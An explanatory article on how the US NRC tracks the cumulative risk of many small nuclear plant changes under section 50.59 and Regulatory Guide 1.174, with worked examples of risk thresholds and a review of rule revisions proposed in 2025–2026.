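### The cumulative reporting that NRC dropped

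The NRC's 1998 proposal for the new rule would have required operators to describe how each change affected safety margins and the probability and consequences of accidents. The agency wanted this information because it was concerned about the cumulative effect of many minimal increases.

Many commenters called the requirement burdensome and unnecessary. Some said it would force them to put numbers on increases they had judged only qualitatively. The NRC dropped the requirement, agreeing that the burden was not justified given the criteria in the final rule and the existing duty to update the safety report.

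At least every 24 months, operators now send the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation. They must keep records of changes to the plant until the license ends, but records of changes to procedures for five years. The NRC can therefore see how many changes an operator has made, but the rule doesn't require anyone to calculate their combined effect.

Two of the eight criteria still limit how much changes can accumulate. Operators can't exceed or alter the barriers' design limits without approval, even slightly. They also can't freely switch to a calculation method that gives more favorable results. Without the second restriction, an operator could make a series of changes look harmless by changing how it measured them.

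### Measuring risk in one unit

Regulatory Guide 1.174 relies on *probabilistic risk assessment*. Engineers model the events that could start an accident and the equipment failures and human errors that could follow. They add up the frequencies of the combinations that would damage the reactor core to get the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of core-damage accidents per year of reactor operation. A second measure, the *large early release frequency*, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before protective measures such as evacuation can take effect.

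The thresholds below come from Revision 3 (2018) of NRC's guide *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, first issued in 1998. They are converted to events per million reactor-years.

| Region | Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| III (very small) | Below 1 | Below 0.1 | NRC will consider the change without a calculation of the plant's total |
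| II | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | NRC will consider the change only if the plant's total is below 100 for core damage and 10 for releases |
| I | Above 10 | Above 1 | NRC will not normally consider the change |

The NRC treats these boundaries as approximate because the models are approximate. An operator can argue that a change slightly over a boundary is acceptable, for example because the calculation was cautious. The agency is stricter under programs that use these thresholds to let operators approve their own changes. An operator can't approve a change on its own if the calculated risk is over the threshold.

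Besides the thresholds, the review requires a change to leave enough safety margin and preserve *defense in depth*, the use of several layers of protection in case one fails.

### Ten very small changes

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 50 per million reactor-years. Its operator requests ten changes, one at a time, each adding 0.9 per million. Each increase is very small under the guide. The table shows how the NRC would classify the same changes if the operator requested them together, assuming they don't affect one another.

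| Changes made | Total increase per million | Core damage frequency per million | Region if requested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50.9 | III |
| 2 | 1.8 | 51.8 | II |
| 10 | 9.0 | 59.0 | II |
| 11 | 9.9 | 59.9 | II |
| 12 | 10.8 | 60.8 | I |

Ten changes bring the total increase close to the upper limit of Region II, and the twelfth takes it past the limit. At a plant that started with a core damage frequency of 95 per million, ten changes would raise it to 104. NRC would not consider the ten changes if they were submitted as a single request, because the resulting frequency would be above 100, but each change would still be very small by itself.

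Under the guide, NRC therefore expects its decisions to account for the cumulative effect of changes, not just the latest increase in risk. Ideally, an operator's risk model includes all earlier changes. If any approved or pending changes are not yet in the model, the operator should list the calculated effect of each. When a result approaches a threshold, the operator should also report the combined effect of previous changes and the trend in risk.

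The guide doesn't set a separate limit on the sum of unrelated changes requested one at a time. At the plant in the table, NRC's reviewers would see the total of 9.0 and could object to the next request, but the guide wouldn't require them to.

### Why the model has to include earlier changes

Adding up separately calculated risk increases can give the wrong total. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once every ten years, and the core is damaged only if two backup pumps both fail. Each pump fails 0.3% of the time, independently of the other, so this sequence contributes 0.9 core damage events per million reactor-years.

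If the operator tests the first pump less often and its failure rate doubles, the contribution rises by 0.9. Doubling only the second pump's failure rate has the same effect. If both rates double, the contribution rises from 0.9 to 3.6. This increase of 2.7 is larger than the sum of the two separate increases, which is 1.8.

An operator whose model already includes the first change would calculate an increase of 1.8 for the second, which falls in Region II, while an operator using the original model would calculate 0.9 and call it very small.

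A cumulative total therefore requires a common unit for every change, which core damage frequency provides, and a plant model that the operator keeps current. Section 50.59 has neither. Without a common unit, an operator can't add a dose increase of 0.1 rem to a judgment that a malfunction is slightly more likely.

Updating the model can also hide the effect of plant changes. Suppose the ten changes raise the calculated core damage frequency from 50 to 59 per million, and new data on equipment failures then lower it to 45. The plant would appear safer than it was originally, although the changes themselves had increased the risk. Engineers could separate the two effects by running a model of the original plant with the new data, just as a controller's developers would rerun v0 on a new simulator build.

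### What the total leaves out

Changes made under section 50.59 are harder to trace. Regulatory Guide 1.174 doesn't cover them, and the list of changes not yet in the model includes only those submitted to the NRC for approval. Changes that weren't submitted should still count toward the total once the operator updates its model to match the plant, but nobody has to report how much they contributed.

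The model may also be incomplete. NRC says that the size of a missing contribution to risk is difficult, if not impossible, to determine because nobody has analyzed it. Some models leave out certain external hazards or the periods when a reactor is shut down. There is no method for explicitly calculating how other influences, including how well the organization performs, affect risk.

The last gap is serious for a measure of cumulative change because it includes the gradual organizational drift that Rasmussen and Dekker described. If a plant's maintenance culture slowly weakened, its calculated risk might not change until equipment began to fail more often.

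The NRC is also concerned about changes that affect many components at once. If an operator inspected a whole class of valves less often, a shared problem could develop in all of them, and the model might greatly underestimate how many would fail at once. The agency therefore expects operators to monitor equipment after a change and correct problems early. Operators keep the monitoring results at the plant for inspectors and don't have to report them routinely.

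Because of these uncertainties, the NRC chose to allow only small increases in risk, even though the law might permit larger ones. It also restricts how operators offset risks in a combined request. Operators shouldn't accept more risk from fairly likely events in exchange for less risk from unlikely ones such as earthquakes, even if the total risk stays the same.

### The rule revisions of 2025 and 2026

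In May 2025, an executive order directed NRC to overhaul its regulations. As of July 9, 2026, the agency had not changed section 50.59 as part of that work. The latest amendment in eCFR is from December 2024, and the minimal-increase test and moving baseline remain. NRC's web page *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* still refers to Regulatory Guide 1.174.

Operators can also now use another industry method, NEI 22-05, instead of the section's criteria. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that the NRC has accepted the method, with some clarifications, since June 2026.

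In March 2026, the NRC also approved Part 53, a separate, optional set of rules that gives risk assessment a central role (Campbell 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*). Its rule on plant changes, according to a copy published by CustomsMobile, still allows minimal increases in the consequences of accidents and minimal decreases in defense in depth. The rule includes changes made since the last update in the baseline.

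On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed a larger revision, with 17 reforms to reactor licensing. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* describes two that would affect section 50.59. One would let operators use risk calculations to show that an increase is minimal, which the NRC declined to allow in 1999. The other would let them make some changes to calculation methods without review if they had an acceptable program for checking those methods.

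Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC hoped to have a final version of its July proposal ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early 2027. In October 2026, the agency completed a different rule, on data from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* called it the first major reactor rule completed under the executive order, so the July proposal was not yet final at that point.

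The proposal could make cumulative change easier to measure, because more changes would have a calculated effect on risk. It could also allow larger total increases in risk without review. If NRC set the threshold for a minimal increase at 1 per million reactor-years and still judged each change separately, an operator could make all ten changes in the example without approval. If the operator also changed how it calculated risk, NRC might find it hard to tell how much of the difference in calculated risk came from the plant changes.
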